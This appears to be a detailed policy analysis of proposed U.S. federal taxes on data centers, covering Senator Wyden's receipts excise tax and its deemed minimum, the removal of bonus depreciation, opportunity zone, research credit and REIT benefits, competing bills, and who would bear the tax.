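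The final cost would also depend on whether companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which the staff did not address. Businesses can usually deduct excise taxes, though not the one on stock buybacks. With a deduction, the 21 percent corporate income tax rate would reduce the net cost of the $40.8 million tax to about $32.2 million for a company with enough taxable profit.

Under the same assumptions, the tax could rise abruptly at the $25 billion threshold. A company with exactly $25 billion of data center assets might spend $500 million a year to run them and use all of the computing itself. It would have no receipts and owe nothing. If it bought one more server, it would pass the threshold and owe about $102 million a year. Congress could phase in the minimum, for example by applying it only to the share of assets above $25 billion.

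### When receipts swing between years

If a data center's receipts were below the minimum one year and above it the next, the operator would pay on the minimum the first year and on actual receipts the second. Over the two years, it would owe more than the rate multiplied by its total receipts. The staff wrote that they might consider a limited tax credit for operators in this situation.

Suppose the hyperscaler in the example rents most of its site to an AI developer in the second year, and its actual receipts rise to $2.5 billion while its costs and minimum stay the same. It would owe $50 million for that year and $90.8 million over the two years. If the tax were based only on actual receipts, it would owe $60 million over the two years.

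A full credit would refund the entire $30.8 million difference and leave a second-year bill of $19.2 million. A limited credit, like the one in the federal corporate alternative minimum tax, might instead reduce the bill only to that year's minimum. The hyperscaler would then get $9.2 million back and pay $40.8 million for the second year.

A full credit would be hard to justify for the hyperscaler. It had low receipts in the first year because it used the computing itself, and the staff designed the minimum to tax that use. A refund would undo that tax because the company later found a tenant. The credit makes more sense for an operator whose new site was half empty in the first year and full in the second, since that operator had less to sell in the first year. To treat the two differently, the law would have to account for how much of the site was in use.

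The credit's timing could also cause problems, because the staff mentioned only the year immediately after a payment on the minimum. If a new site took three years to fill, the operator might pay on the minimum in the first two years and on actual receipts in the third. Taken literally, the staff's description means the credit would cover the second year's extra tax but not the first year's. An operator whose receipts fell would get no credit unless receipts later recovered.

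### What the IRS would need to check a return

To check a return that uses actual receipts, the IRS would need the operator's sales records and a list of which customers are affiliates. Checking the minimum would require much more information for each site: what every asset cost and when it went into service, what the operator spent during the year, and how much of the computing each large customer used.

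Electricity use and rent are easy to confirm because utilities meter and bill each site's use, and leases show the rent. Mark Warner's bill would also require AI data center operators to report their electricity use to the government, giving the IRS another figure to compare. Equipment is harder to track because companies move servers between buildings, so the IRS would need records for individual machines or groups of them.

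Shared costs would be easier to dispute. If one team of engineers looks after twenty sites, the company has to divide their wages among the sites. Often the division would not change the company's total tax. If all twenty sites have receipts below their minimums, moving $100 million of wages from one site to another lowers one minimum and raises the other by the same amount. But if a site's receipts are well above its minimum, extra costs there do not increase its tax. Under the assumptions in the worked example, a company would save $2.4 million a year by moving $100 million of wages to that site from one with receipts below its minimum. It could save the same amount by assigning the engineers to a research department that is not part of any data center.

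An operator may also not know whether the thresholds apply. If an AI developer spent $500 million a year with each of four cloud companies, its $2 billion total would make it a major data center payor, but each company would see only the $500 million it received. The developer would need to tell the operators, or the IRS would have to collect spending figures from large customers and notify their suppliers. A register of large customers would let operators look up which ones are over the threshold.

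Lautz and colleagues warn that the undefined terms could make the tax hard to administer unless the Treasury Department and the IRS issue further regulations. The minimum would at least spare the IRS the usual transfer pricing dispute over what price two unrelated companies would have agreed on. If Congress wrote the markup and the asset portion into the law, an examiner would only have to verify costs. If Congress left them to the Treasury, companies would lobby over both percentages, which could change a single site's tax bill by tens of millions of dollars a year.

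## The tax breaks data centers would lose

The package would also take away tax breaks that data center companies and their investors now use. The Senate Finance Committee left the REIT rules off its October list, but a narrower version of the August change is still in the draft, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Recommends Opportunity Zone Regulatory Reforms to Spur Investment* (2026).

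According to the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry trade group that relied on a November 3 summary by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the draft would end 100 percent bonus depreciation for data center assets and restrict opportunity zone benefits. It would also exclude data center equipment and construction costs from the research credit and change the REIT rules for some privately held companies.

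### Bonus depreciation

Bonus depreciation lets a business deduct the price of its servers at once instead of on the usual five-year schedule. Congress restored the full deduction in 2025 for property put into service after January 19 of that year, as BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* explains.

Much of the cost of an AI data center qualifies for the full deduction. Compute Law Blog lists servers, AI chips, networking gear, and equipment for cooling and power distribution as eligible, with no dollar limit. The building's shell does not qualify because it is depreciated over 39 years. But an owner can hire engineers to identify parts of the building that belong on a shorter schedule, and those parts also qualify.

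The deduction is worth most to a company with large profits to offset. A company whose deductions exceed its profits carries the loss forward to later years, so a neo-cloud that is not yet profitable might wait years for the benefit. Such a company would lose less than Google or Microsoft if Congress ended the deduction.

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent corporate income tax. The table compares the full first-year deduction with the ordinary five-year schedule.

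| Year | Deduction with the bonus | Tax saved | Deduction on the five-year schedule | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $210 million | $200 million | $42 million |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | $320 million | $67.2 million |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $192 million | $40.3 million |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | $115.2 million | $24.2 million |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | $57.6 million | $12.1 million |
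| Total | $1 billion | $210 million | $1 billion | $210 million |

The five-year schedule runs into a sixth year because tax law generally treats equipment as if the business started using it halfway through the first year.

With or without the bonus, the company deducts $1 billion and saves $210 million in tax. Without it, the company pays $168 million more tax in the first year and $168 million less over the next five, so it loses the use of that money in the meantime. If it could earn 7 percent a year on the money, the savings on the five-year schedule would be worth about $187 million at the time of the purchase. The loss is about $23 million, or 2.3 percent of the price of the servers. At 5 percent it would be $17 million, and at 10 percent $31 million.

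Neither the Senate Finance Committee nor the Real Estate Roundtable mentions a special depreciation schedule for data centers, so companies would presumably use the ordinary one, which would cost them less than a slower schedule would.

Losing bonus depreciation would probably cost a hyperscaler less than the excise tax. The $10 billion site in the earlier example had $7 billion of servers, and losing the bonus on them would cost about $162 million at a 7 percent discount rate. That is roughly four years of the site's $40.8 million annual excise tax. The hyperscaler would face the loss again whenever it replaced the servers, but it would owe the excise tax every year.

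The government's gain would also come early and then fade. If a company bought $1 billion of servers every year, it would pay $168 million more tax in the first year without the bonus and $101 million more in the second. By the sixth year it would pay nothing extra, because its deductions for servers bought that year and in the previous five would total $1 billion, the same as with the bonus.

Mark Warner's bill, which would deny the bonus to AI data centers, would also raise most of its revenue early. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, including $26 billion in the first four years. They expect it to reduce revenue from 2034 on, because companies would still be deducting older equipment while their new investment slowed. Their ten-year estimate falls to $18.2 billion when they include the effect of a slightly smaller economy.

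Wyden's version could raise more than Warner's because it has no minimum share of AI work. Lautz and colleagues assumed in their central estimate that half of data centers would meet Warner's AI test and that a tenth of those would be exempt as green buildings. Without those two conditions, the same calculation gives about $66 billion over ten years. That may still be low. It implies that companies will put about $144 billion of affected equipment into U.S. data centers in 2027, while Wyden's staff expected hyperscalers to spend $700 billion on data centers in 2026. The $700 billion presumably includes buildings and sites abroad, but those probably don't explain the whole gap.

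The total would also depend on whether the change covers new equipment in old buildings. In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff proposed ending the incentives "on a new-construction, go-forward basis" and denying the bonus for assets that "build and supply a new data center". Under that wording, a company could fill a 2019 building with new AI chips and still deduct their cost at once. Because buildings outlast several generations of servers, older sites could keep this advantage for decades.

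The October draft may have closed that gap. The committee's release refers to data centers without the word "new", and the Real Estate Roundtable describes the change as covering "data center assets". If the draft has no other limit, replacement servers in an old building would also lose the bonus. Neither description suggests that companies would have to pay back deductions they have already taken.

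### Opportunity zones

An investor who sells shares at a profit can defer tax on the gain by putting it into an opportunity zone fund. The fund must keep at least 90 percent of its assets in zone property, according to the law firm Troutman.

Congress made the Opportunity Zone program permanent in 2025 and increased the reward for rural investments. Under the new rules, described in Compute Law Blog's *Opportunity Zone tax breaks for AI data center investment*, investors can postpone tax on the gain they invest for five years and then exclude 10 percent of that gain, or 30 percent if they invested through a rural fund. An investor who keeps the stake for at least ten years also owes no tax on its growth.

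Without the program, an investor with a $100 million gain and a 20 percent tax rate would owe $20 million now. With it, the investor would owe $18 million five years later for an investment in an ordinary zone, or $14 million for one in a rural zone. If the stake in the fund grew to $180 million over ten years, the investor would also save $16 million in tax on the growth.

A fund that buys an existing building normally has to spend as much on improvements as it paid for the building, but in a rural zone it has to spend only half as much. This could help a developer turn an empty factory into a data center, but it makes no difference to one that builds on open land.

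The new zones take effect on January 1, 2027, and last ten years. The Real Estate Roundtable reported that the Treasury Department designated 6,576 of them, including 2,594 in rural areas. Data centers suit rural zones because they need a lot of land but few workers nearby.

The Democratic staff wanted to bar opportunity zone funds from investing in new data centers because the sites "do not create substantial long-term employment" or other direct benefits in low-income communities. The jobs argument is strong, since a finished data center employs few people relative to its cost. The claim about other benefits is weaker, because a data center can pay a lot of property tax to the community unless local officials have waived it to attract the project.

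Lautz and colleagues argue that discouraging data centers would cost towns jobs, growth and tax revenue. But opportunity zones affect where companies build as well as how much. If a fund could not invest in a data center, it could put the same money into housing or a factory in the same zone, which might employ more local people. The community would lose out only if no other project replaced the data center.

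Some Republicans also want to limit tax breaks for data centers. The Real Estate Roundtable lists Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri with Wyden and House Democrats as sources of proposals that include limits on opportunity zones and bonus depreciation. Such agreement on opportunity zones is unusual because Republicans created the program in 2017 and made it permanent in 2025.

Hyperscalers may not use the rural incentives much. SEJ's *Rural Data Centers Are in for a Big Federal Tax Break* (2026) describes some as not eager to take the money. One likely reason is that they pay for data centers mostly with profits and borrowing, while the program is for investors with capital gains. The program would be more useful to a developer that raises money from wealthy families to build a site for a hyperscaler. If hyperscalers stay away, ending the break would cost them little and raise little money.

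Investors who do want the tax break can start using the rural rules in January. The August version would have applied only to new data centers. If the October draft keeps that limit, these investors will have a reason to start projects before Congress acts.

### The research credit

A tax credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size because it reduces the tax itself. Under the version of the research credit that many companies use, a business gets a credit for 14 percent of the amount by which its research spending exceeds half its average for the previous three years. Suppose a company gets another $100 million of spending accepted as research. Its credit rises by $14 million, but the higher average reduces its credits over the next three years by about $7 million, leaving a gain of about $7 million. By comparison, having to spread out the deduction for $100 million of servers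 would cost the company about $2.3 million.

The credit mainly covers researchers' wages, supplies, and payments for outside research and rented computing. Under current law, land and depreciable property, such as buildings and servers, don't count as supplies. A company might still try to claim some of the cost of an unusual new data center by arguing that its design or construction is experimental.

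On October 7, Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked the IRS to examine whether large technology companies were improperly claiming the credit for AI data center development. About two weeks later, Wyden also targeted the credit. His draft would exclude data center equipment and construction costs from it, the Real Estate Roundtable reported. The exclusion might change little for a company that follows the current rules closely, but it would matter more if companies have been claiming these costs and the IRS has been accepting them.

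The Senate Finance Committee described the change more broadly, as removing research and development credits for data centers. Those could in theory include credits for the wages of engineers who develop AI models on the servers, although the Roundtable's description suggests a narrower rule. An AI developer can currently count some of what it pays a cloud company for computing used in research toward the credit, but not the price of its own servers. If the draft doesn't change the rule for rented computing, developers that rent would keep an advantage over those that buy.

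### Rents that REITs collect

An ordinary company pays 21 percent tax on its profits before it distributes them. If it makes a $100 million profit renting out a data center, its shareholders receive $79 million at most. A REIT can pass on the full $100 million, and its shareholders then pay any tax they owe. A pension fund that owes no tax keeps its full share.

To qualify as a REIT, a company must get at least 75 percent of its gross income from real estate, and at least 95 percent from real estate and passive investments such as shares and bonds. If data center rent no longer counted as real estate income, it would have to fit within the remaining 5 percent. A REIT with $1 billion of gross income could collect only $50 million of such rent before it risked losing its REIT status and the tax break on all its other income.

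The August proposal to exclude rents from new data centers could therefore have forced many REITs to stop investing in them. The October draft applies only to "certain privately held" REITs and to "newly acquired data center rents", in the Real Estate Roundtable's words. Large publicly traded REITs, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, would apparently keep their current treatment.

The word "acquired" may also make the date of purchase matter more than the date of construction. A private REIT that bought a data center built in 2015 after the law took effect could lose the benefit, while one that already owned the building would keep it. It is less clear whether a private REIT would keep the benefit if it built a new data center on land it had owned for years.

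A REIT could avoid the limit by putting a data center in a taxable subsidiary, which pays corporate tax on its own profits. In 2025, Congress raised the cap on such subsidiaries from 20 to 25 percent of a REIT's assets. DLA Piper expected the change to help data center landlords (*REIT Tax News September 2025*, 2025). A REIT that mostly owns apartments could fit a few data centers under the cap, but a private REIT that specializes in data centers would have too many to fit.

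Meanwhile, the REIT industry has asked for more favorable rules. In May 2026, its trade association asked the IRS to confirm that deposits, prepayments and unfinished construction for data centers count as real estate assets, according to DLA Piper's *REIT Tax News June 2026* (2026). REITs must keep at least 75 percent of their assets in real estate, cash and government securities, so the IRS's answer affects how much they can spend on a site before it opens.

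### Unneeded subsidy or penalty?

Wyden's staff called the incentives "unnecessary and wasteful" because companies are already building data centers as fast as they can. Public Citizen supported ending all three breaks on the August list. Ramzanali says preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom.

The history of bonus depreciation supports the staff's argument. Under the 2017 tax law, the first-year deduction fell from 100 percent of an asset's cost in 2022 to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent at the start of 2025. The staff date the data center boom to the end of 2023, so it began while the tax break was shrinking. The tax break is also worth only about 2 percent of a server's price, which is unlikely to decide whether a company builds a site it expects to be very profitable.

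The tax breaks could still determine whether barely profitable projects get built, especially by smaller companies that pay more to borrow. The boom may also end, while the tax change would be permanent. A boom is not by itself a good reason to single out data centers, because the same reasoning would apply to any industry that is investing heavily, and Congress would have to review each industry's deductions as its fortunes changed.

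Roundtable Weekly, the Real Estate Roundtable's newsletter, calls Wyden's changes "discriminatory tax penalties" and rejects the word "incentives" because the changes would exclude data centers from rules that apply to many kinds of investment. Lautz and colleagues similarly argue that a neutral tax code would let every business recover its investment costs and then tax the profits. In *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, Leddy found that neutrality was a common theme among experts with different policy views.

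Bonus depreciation is available across industries, so a farmer can use it for a tractor and a carmaker for a robot. If only data centers lost it, some investment would move to other industries for tax reasons alone. The IRS would also have to check where equipment is used, since an AI chip in an office workstation would get the full deduction and the same chip in a data center would not.

But a deduction available to every industry can still be a subsidy. An income tax is meant to apply to profit, and a server that will work for five years has not lost all its value in the first, so by that standard deducting its full cost immediately is a subsidy. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation counts faster depreciation among the tax code's special benefits. Supporters of immediate deductions think the tax should instead apply to the cash a business has left after its investments, which would make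 the five-year schedule a penalty on buying equipment.

Borrowing strengthens the case for calling the current rule a subsidy. A company that buys servers with a loan can generally deduct the full price immediately and also deduct the interest, within limits. A tax on cash flow would not allow both deductions. If the servers earn just enough to repay the loan with interest, the immediate deduction already cancels out the tax on that return, so the interest deduction makes the tax rate negative.

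The neutrality argument is weaker for the other breaks. Opportunity zones already favor some places over others, and Congress excludes golf courses, casinos and liquor stores from the tax break. Adding data centers to that list would be a small change in principle. REITs are an exception to the corporate tax, and Congress has always had to decide which income qualifies. For example, rent that depends on a tenant's profits generally does not. Excluding construction costs from the research credit may mostly enforce an existing limit.

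Critics therefore have a good case that ending bonus depreciation only for data centers would treat them worse than other industries. Wyden could answer that data centers deserve worse treatment because they strain power grids and may displace workers. That would be an argument for a penalty, but the staff presented this part of the plan as removing a subsidy.

Lautz and colleagues criticize Warner's bill but expect it to reduce the long-run size of the economy by less than 0.05 percent. They also point out that changing the timing of deductions would raise little money in the long run, which is a serious problem if Congress wants to pay for permanent benefits. Wyden's staff planned to get what they called a "consistent revenue stream" from the excise tax.

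### Competing proposals

Wyden's draft is the broadest of the federal proposals below, which overlap in several places.

| Proposal | Federal tax breaks it would limit | Which data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden's October draft | Bonus depreciation, opportunity zones, the research credit and some private REIT rents | Data centers in general, with limits for REITs |
| Warner's S. 5054 | Bonus depreciation | Those with at least 20 percent AI use, unless they meet a green building standard |
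| House bill backed by Pappas | 100 percent bonus depreciation and opportunity zones | Data centers in general |
| Moreno's plan | None; it would tax state and local incentives | Any that receive such an incentive |

Warner's bill would apply to equipment that enters service after the bill becomes law, including new servers in old buildings. The U.S. Senate text exempts data centers with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The exemption could reduce what the bill raises. At a 7 percent discount rate, keeping bonus depreciation on $7 billion of servers would be worth about $162 million, which would probably far exceed the cost of certification. Lautz and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of otherwise affected data centers would have the certificate, or 25 percent in their low-revenue scenario. Both shares look low given how much the exemption could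 be worth.

The House bill would exclude data centers from two tax breaks that Congress expanded in 2025. Congressman Chris Pappas said that the breaks were speeding up construction and that towns should be able to decide what suits them. Ending the breaks could make some projects less attractive to developers, but it would not give towns any new power over projects.

Wyden's draft may have the best chance of a hearing. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the Real Estate Roundtable expects Wyden to return as chair of the Finance Committee. His office could combine parts of the other bills with his own, although Trump could veto the combined bill.

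Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would leave the federal breaks alone. He proposed a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data center (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). If a county waived $10 million of property tax, the company would owe the federal government $10 million instead. The waiver would save the company nothing, and the county would do better to collect the tax itself.

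Virginia's sales tax exemptions for data centers are worth nearly $2 billion a year, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. State legislators kept the exemptions in 2026 but agreed to a new tax on data centers' electricity use. Under Moreno's plan, Virginia would have a strong reason to repeal the exemptions, since the companies would otherwise pay the same amount to the federal government.

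Moreno's plan would make it harder for states to bid against each other with special deals, but they could still compete by keeping taxes low for everyone. Oregon, for example, has no general sales tax, so a data center there pays none on its servers even without a special exemption. Unless the law treated the lack of a sales tax as an incentive, the company would owe nothing extra, and states without one would become more attractive places to build.

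## Who would bear the excise tax and what it could do to investment

A receipts tax takes a larger share of profit from companies with lower profit margins, meaning those that keep less of their receipts after costs. If the tax rate is t and the margin before the tax is m, the tax takes t/m of the profit. A 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of profit at a 10 percent margin and 7.5 percent at a 40 percent margin. Lautz and colleagues warn that a 4 percent tax could take 40 percent or even 200 percent of a firm's net income. Under the formula, those figures correspond to margins of 10 and 2 percent.

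The corporate income tax would take up to another 21 percent. The August white paper and the Senate Finance Committee's October release both leave open whether operators could deduct the excise tax from their taxable income. The table shows the share of profit the taxes would take with and without the deduction.

| Profit margin | 1% excise tax alone | 3% excise tax alone | 3% excise tax plus income tax, if deductible | 3% excise tax plus income tax, if not deductible |
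|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% | 68.4% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 44.7% | 51% |
| 15% | 6.7% | 20% | 36.8% | 41% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

With a 3 percent excise tax, the two taxes together would exceed profit only at margins below 3 percent if the excise tax is deductible, or below about 3.8 percent if it is not.

Many large companies pay much less than the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate. Ramzanali, citing the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, gives effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Immediate deductions for equipment probably explain part of the gap, so these rates would rise for a while if data centers lost bonus depreciation. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. An unprofitable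 company that sold computing from its own data centers would still owe the excise tax.

### Cato's estimates

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the best-known calculation of the combined burden. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel 2026) adds a 3 percent receipts tax to an existing model of the taxes a data center pays in 12 locations. The model, from the Tax Foundation paper *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak 2025), describes an independent $1 billion site with $220 million of annual revenue and a 15 percent margin, or $33 million of profit before tax.

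A 3 percent tax would cost this site $6.6 million a year, or 20 percent of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, the site already pays 80 percent of its profit in federal, state and local taxes, so the total would reach 100 percent. When Michel lowered the profit margin to 10 percent, total taxes exceeded 100 percent of profit in four of the 12 locations and 90 percent in eight.

Most of that burden comes from taxes Wyden did not propose. In Santa Clara, the site pays $12 million a year in sales tax on equipment, $7.1 million in tax on land and buildings, and $3 million in property tax on equipment. Federal and out-of-state income taxes add about $4.2 million. The next table applies Michel's method to several of Walczak's locations at the 15 percent margin. The last row leaves out every tax the site's own state and local governments charge.

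| Location | Current taxes as a share of profit | With a 1% excise tax | With a 3% excise tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara County, California | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Elk Grove, Illinois | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 49% | 56% | 69% |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| No home state or local taxes | 13% | 19% | 33% |

Michel's result therefore depends on including state and local taxes. Even at a 10 percent margin, the excise tax and a full 21 percent income tax would together take about half the profit. Counting local taxes is still fair because an investor has to pay all of them, but Wyden's tax would be the smaller part of the total in Santa Clara.

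Michel also assumed the 3 percent rate. He was responding to the August white paper's "low single-digit rate", and the October release gives no number. At 4 percent, the Santa Clara total would be 106 percent.

Michel did not include two features that could lower the tax cost. If the excise tax were deductible, its net cost would fall from $6.6 million to about $5.2 million. The August relief for assets from before 2024 could also apply, because Michel used Walczak's figures for an established site. The building accounts for $225 million of the modeled site's $1 billion cost. If only the building predates 2024, the relief would reduce the excise tax by 22.5 percent.

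The assumed profit may be too low to attract investors. A $33 million profit on a $1 billion site is a 3.3 percent annual return before tax, less than an investor could often earn on government bonds. The return would make more sense if the company had borrowed most of the money and already subtracted the interest. Otherwise, developers would avoid a site like this in Santa Clara even without Wyden's tax. Michel's calculation is evidence that the tax could hurt weak projects, but it is weaker support for his warning that the tax could "end new data center development".

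### Repeated taxation along the supply chain

Gross receipts taxes often apply several times before a product reaches its final buyer, which Lautz and colleagues call "tax pyramiding". Suppose a landlord rents a building to a neo-cloud for $20 million, the neo-cloud sells $200 million of computing to an AI developer, and the developer sells $300 million of AI services. A 2 percent tax on every company's receipts would raise $400,000 from the landlord, $4 million from the neo-cloud and $6 million from the developer. The total of $10.4 million is about 3.5 percent of the developer's sales.

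Wyden's tax would usually apply only to the neo-cloud in this chain, because it operates the data center. The landlord would owe nothing if it only leased out the building, and the AI developer would owe nothing on sales of a service that runs on someone else's servers. The tax also would not apply to chip makers or electric utilities. Taxing only the operator would therefore avoid most of the repeated taxation that makes general gross receipts taxes unpopular with economists.

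Some double taxation would remain. One data center operator may buy backup storage from another and include the cost in its own prices. The seller would owe tax on the storage, and the buyer would owe tax on receipts that include its cost. A cloud company might also rent a neo-cloud's servers during a shortage and resell the capacity. The neo-cloud would owe tax on its sale, but the white paper does not explain whether the cloud company would also owe tax on the resale. Congress could prevent this by letting operators subtract what they pay other taxed operators.

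Walczak found that data centers in five of the 12 locations already face state or local gross receipts taxes or similar levies, and the federal tax would add to these. In Quincy, Washington, the model site pays $4.62 million a year, or 2.1 percent of its revenue. A 3 percent federal tax would bring the combined rate there to 5.1 percent.

A receipts tax can also encourage a company to do more of its own work. Suppose two medium-sized AI developers offer the same service, and neither is large enough for the deemed minimum to apply to its data centers. One rents computing from a neo-cloud and may pay the tax through a higher price. The other owns its servers, doesn't sell computing separately and might owe nothing. The minimum would reduce the advantage of owning servers for the largest companies but leave it in place for smaller ones.

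### Who would pay in the end

The operator would pay the tax to the IRS, but it could try to recover the cost by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. To recover all of a 3 percent tax from customers, it would have to raise prices by about 3.1 percent, because the tax would also apply to the increase.

At first, operators' shareholders would probably bear much of the tax. An operator with a finished data center will usually keep it open as long as revenue covers its running costs, so the tax would not immediately reduce the supply of computing. If operators already charge as much as customers will pay, they could not raise prices much without losing sales. Long contracts could also delay price increases, although a contract that lets the operator pass on new taxes would shift the cost to the customer right away.

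Over time, customers would probably pay more of the tax. If the tax lowered the return on new data centers, companies would build fewer of them, and computing would be scarcer and more expensive than without the tax. Prices might still fall as chips improve, but more slowly. New construction would recover once prices were high enough to cover the tax.

AI users might barely notice the tax. If a developer charges $20 a month for a subscription and spends $8 of it on rented computing, a 3.1 percent increase in the price of computing would add about 25 cents to its monthly costs. The developer might keep the subscription at $20 and lower its usage limits slightly. But a business that spends $10 million a year on cloud computing would notice an extra $310,000, even if it never uses AI.

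Some operators could gain from higher prices. Under the August white paper, a smaller operator with half its assets dating from before 2024 would owe 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. If market prices rose by 3.1 percent, its receipts after the excise tax would be about 1.5 percent higher than before.

A company that uses its data centers to show advertising would have a harder time passing on the cost. Advertisers bid according to how many sales they expect an ad to bring in, and a tax on the servers would not increase those sales. Meta's shareholders would therefore probably bear a larger share of a tax on Meta's own computing than Amazon's shareholders would of a tax on the computing Amazon rents out.

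Suppliers might also absorb some of the cost. An operator that takes in $100 million a year and spends $50 million on chips could recover a 3 percent tax by getting a 6 percent discount on the chips. But chip makers sell worldwide and have little reason to offer that discount if foreign buyers will pay full price. Landowners cannot move their land abroad, so the tax could reduce what developers would pay for a large site with a grid connection.

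### Would hyperscalers bear most of it?

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff say most of the cost would fall on the companies "causing the data center boom and most able to pay", because hyperscalers and other very large companies make a huge share of the investment. That supports the claim that these companies would pay most of the tax to the government, but it does not show that they would lose a larger share of their profits than other companies would.

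Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of about 37 percent in 2024. At a 3 percent tax rate, a hypothetical hyperscaler with that margin and $50 billion in data center receipts would owe $1.5 billion, while a neo-cloud with a 10 percent margin and $2 billion in receipts would owe $60 million. The hyperscaler would pay 96 percent of their combined tax, but it would lose only about 8 percent of its profit, compared with 30 percent for the neo-cloud.

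Michel makes the same objection and argues that the tax would burden the least profitable operators most. Debt could make the burden more uneven, because a receipts tax doesn't allow a deduction for interest. A neo-cloud that borrows heavily to buy chips might have little profit left after interest to cover the tax.

Market power makes the final burden harder to predict. Economists usually expect highly competitive firms to pass a lasting cost increase on to customers, because these firms have no excess profit to absorb it. In a simple model with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, a monopoly passes on half of a small per-unit tax. With some other demand curves, it can pass on more. Hyperscalers compete with each other, but customers may find it expensive to move their software and data, so neither extreme describes them well.

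A small operator could also have trouble raising its prices if its main customer is a hyperscaler with many other suppliers. But the hyperscaler could not easily avoid the tax by building its own site, because the minimum would apply there too. If computing is scarce, the operator might then be able to pass on most of the tax.

Under the August white paper, a neo-cloud with new chips and a hyperscaler as its main customer would get neither the exclusion for small local operators nor the relief for older assets, even if its profits were small. Congress could help such a company by exempting every operator's first $1 billion of receipts. In the example, the neo-cloud's tax would fall by half to $30 million, while the hyperscaler's would fall by only 2 percent. The exemption would still not help a large but unprofitable company.

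### What the tax could do to new construction

For Walczak's $1 billion site, a 3 percent excise tax would reduce the annual return by about two-thirds of a percentage point if the operator could not raise prices. A project expected to earn 15 percent a year would still earn more than 14 percent. A project expected to earn 8 percent would earn about 7.3 percent, and might no longer be worth building if financing cost 7.5 percent.

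The tax would also make a failed project more expensive. An income tax falls when profits fall, and a company with other profitable businesses can often use the project's losses to reduce its tax bill. A receipts tax is due as long as there are sales, even if the project loses money. Michel objects that the government would tax the investment before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which matters most for neo-clouds still trying to fill their first sites.

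Evidence from the states suggests that companies consider taxes when deciding where to build, but the effect of taxes is hard to separate from that of other factors. Walczak lists electricity, climate, land, regulation and distance to users among those factors, and argues that the growth of data centers in Nebraska, North Carolina and Wyoming shows that taxes matter. But land or electricity could also have attracted projects to those states.

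California is the strongest example of a tax that drives projects away. It is the only state in Walczak's comparison that charges sales tax on data center equipment, which costs the model site $72.7 million in its first year, as much as 11 years of a 3 percent excise tax. Walczak says many California companies have put data centers in other states, far more often than a wish to spread out their sites would explain. In a separate analysis, the Tax Foundation warned that charging sales tax in Wyoming could send projects to Nebraska or Iowa.

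Other places have kept their data centers despite high taxes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, Walczak's model site would pay about $12 million a year in state and local taxes, more than three times as much as in Charlotte. Data centers provided 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, according to a National Taxpayers Union study described in The Center Square's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. The study cited a projection that property tax on data center equipment alone would bring in over $1.3 billion in 2026. Loudoun already has dense networks and many potential customers, so a new location might not be able to tax data centers as heavily.

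Quincy is a closer comparison because Washington's tax also applies to receipts. Companies have built a cluster of data centers there despite a 2.1 percent rate, which is within the range Wyden's staff suggested. But Quincy has cheap hydroelectric power, and Washington has exempted much of the equipment from sales tax. The state may soon provide a better test. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* reports that Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed ending its last tax exemption for new data centers.

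A state may need a sales tax exemption to compete for data centers, but the exemption alone will not bring in many. Supporters of state tax breaks often point to the construction they attract, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* connects the incentives in Virginia, Nevada and Texas with heavy construction there, including 54 permits for new data centers in Virginia in 2025. But Robinson reports that 38 to 40 states offer sales tax exemptions, and most of them do not have an industry the size of Virginia's.

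State comparisons also probably overstate how strongly companies would respond to a federal tax. A developer can often avoid a Wyoming tax by building in Nebraska instead, where the climate, the law and the distance to customers are similar. Wyden's tax would apply in both states, so the developer could avoid it only by canceling the project or building it abroad.

### Moving abroad

Lautz and colleagues also warn that if data centers move overseas, other AI investment could follow. Wyden's staff said the U.S. lead and non-tax barriers would limit such moves, but did not estimate by how much.

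Higher electricity prices abroad could cancel out the tax savings from moving a data center. Walczak's model site uses about 280 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a $6.6 million excise tax equals about 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity cost that much more abroad, the move would save nothing, even before other costs. A site full of expensive AI chips would probably have higher receipts per kilowatt-hour, so it would take a larger price difference to cancel out the savings.

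A foreign site also needs a grid connection, permits and a reliable supply of chips. The U.S. government can restrict exports of advanced chips, and some customers, such as government agencies, may require that their data stay in the United States. Other countries also charge their own taxes. These barriers would often outweigh a tax of 1 to 4 percent, but they are weaker in a country such as Canada, which is close to the United States and has plenty of hydroelectric power.

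Existing buildings would stay where they are, so any shift would come mostly from new projects and replacement servers. Computing for AI training could move most easily. A company planning several training sites might move one of them to Canada and leave the rest of its plans unchanged.

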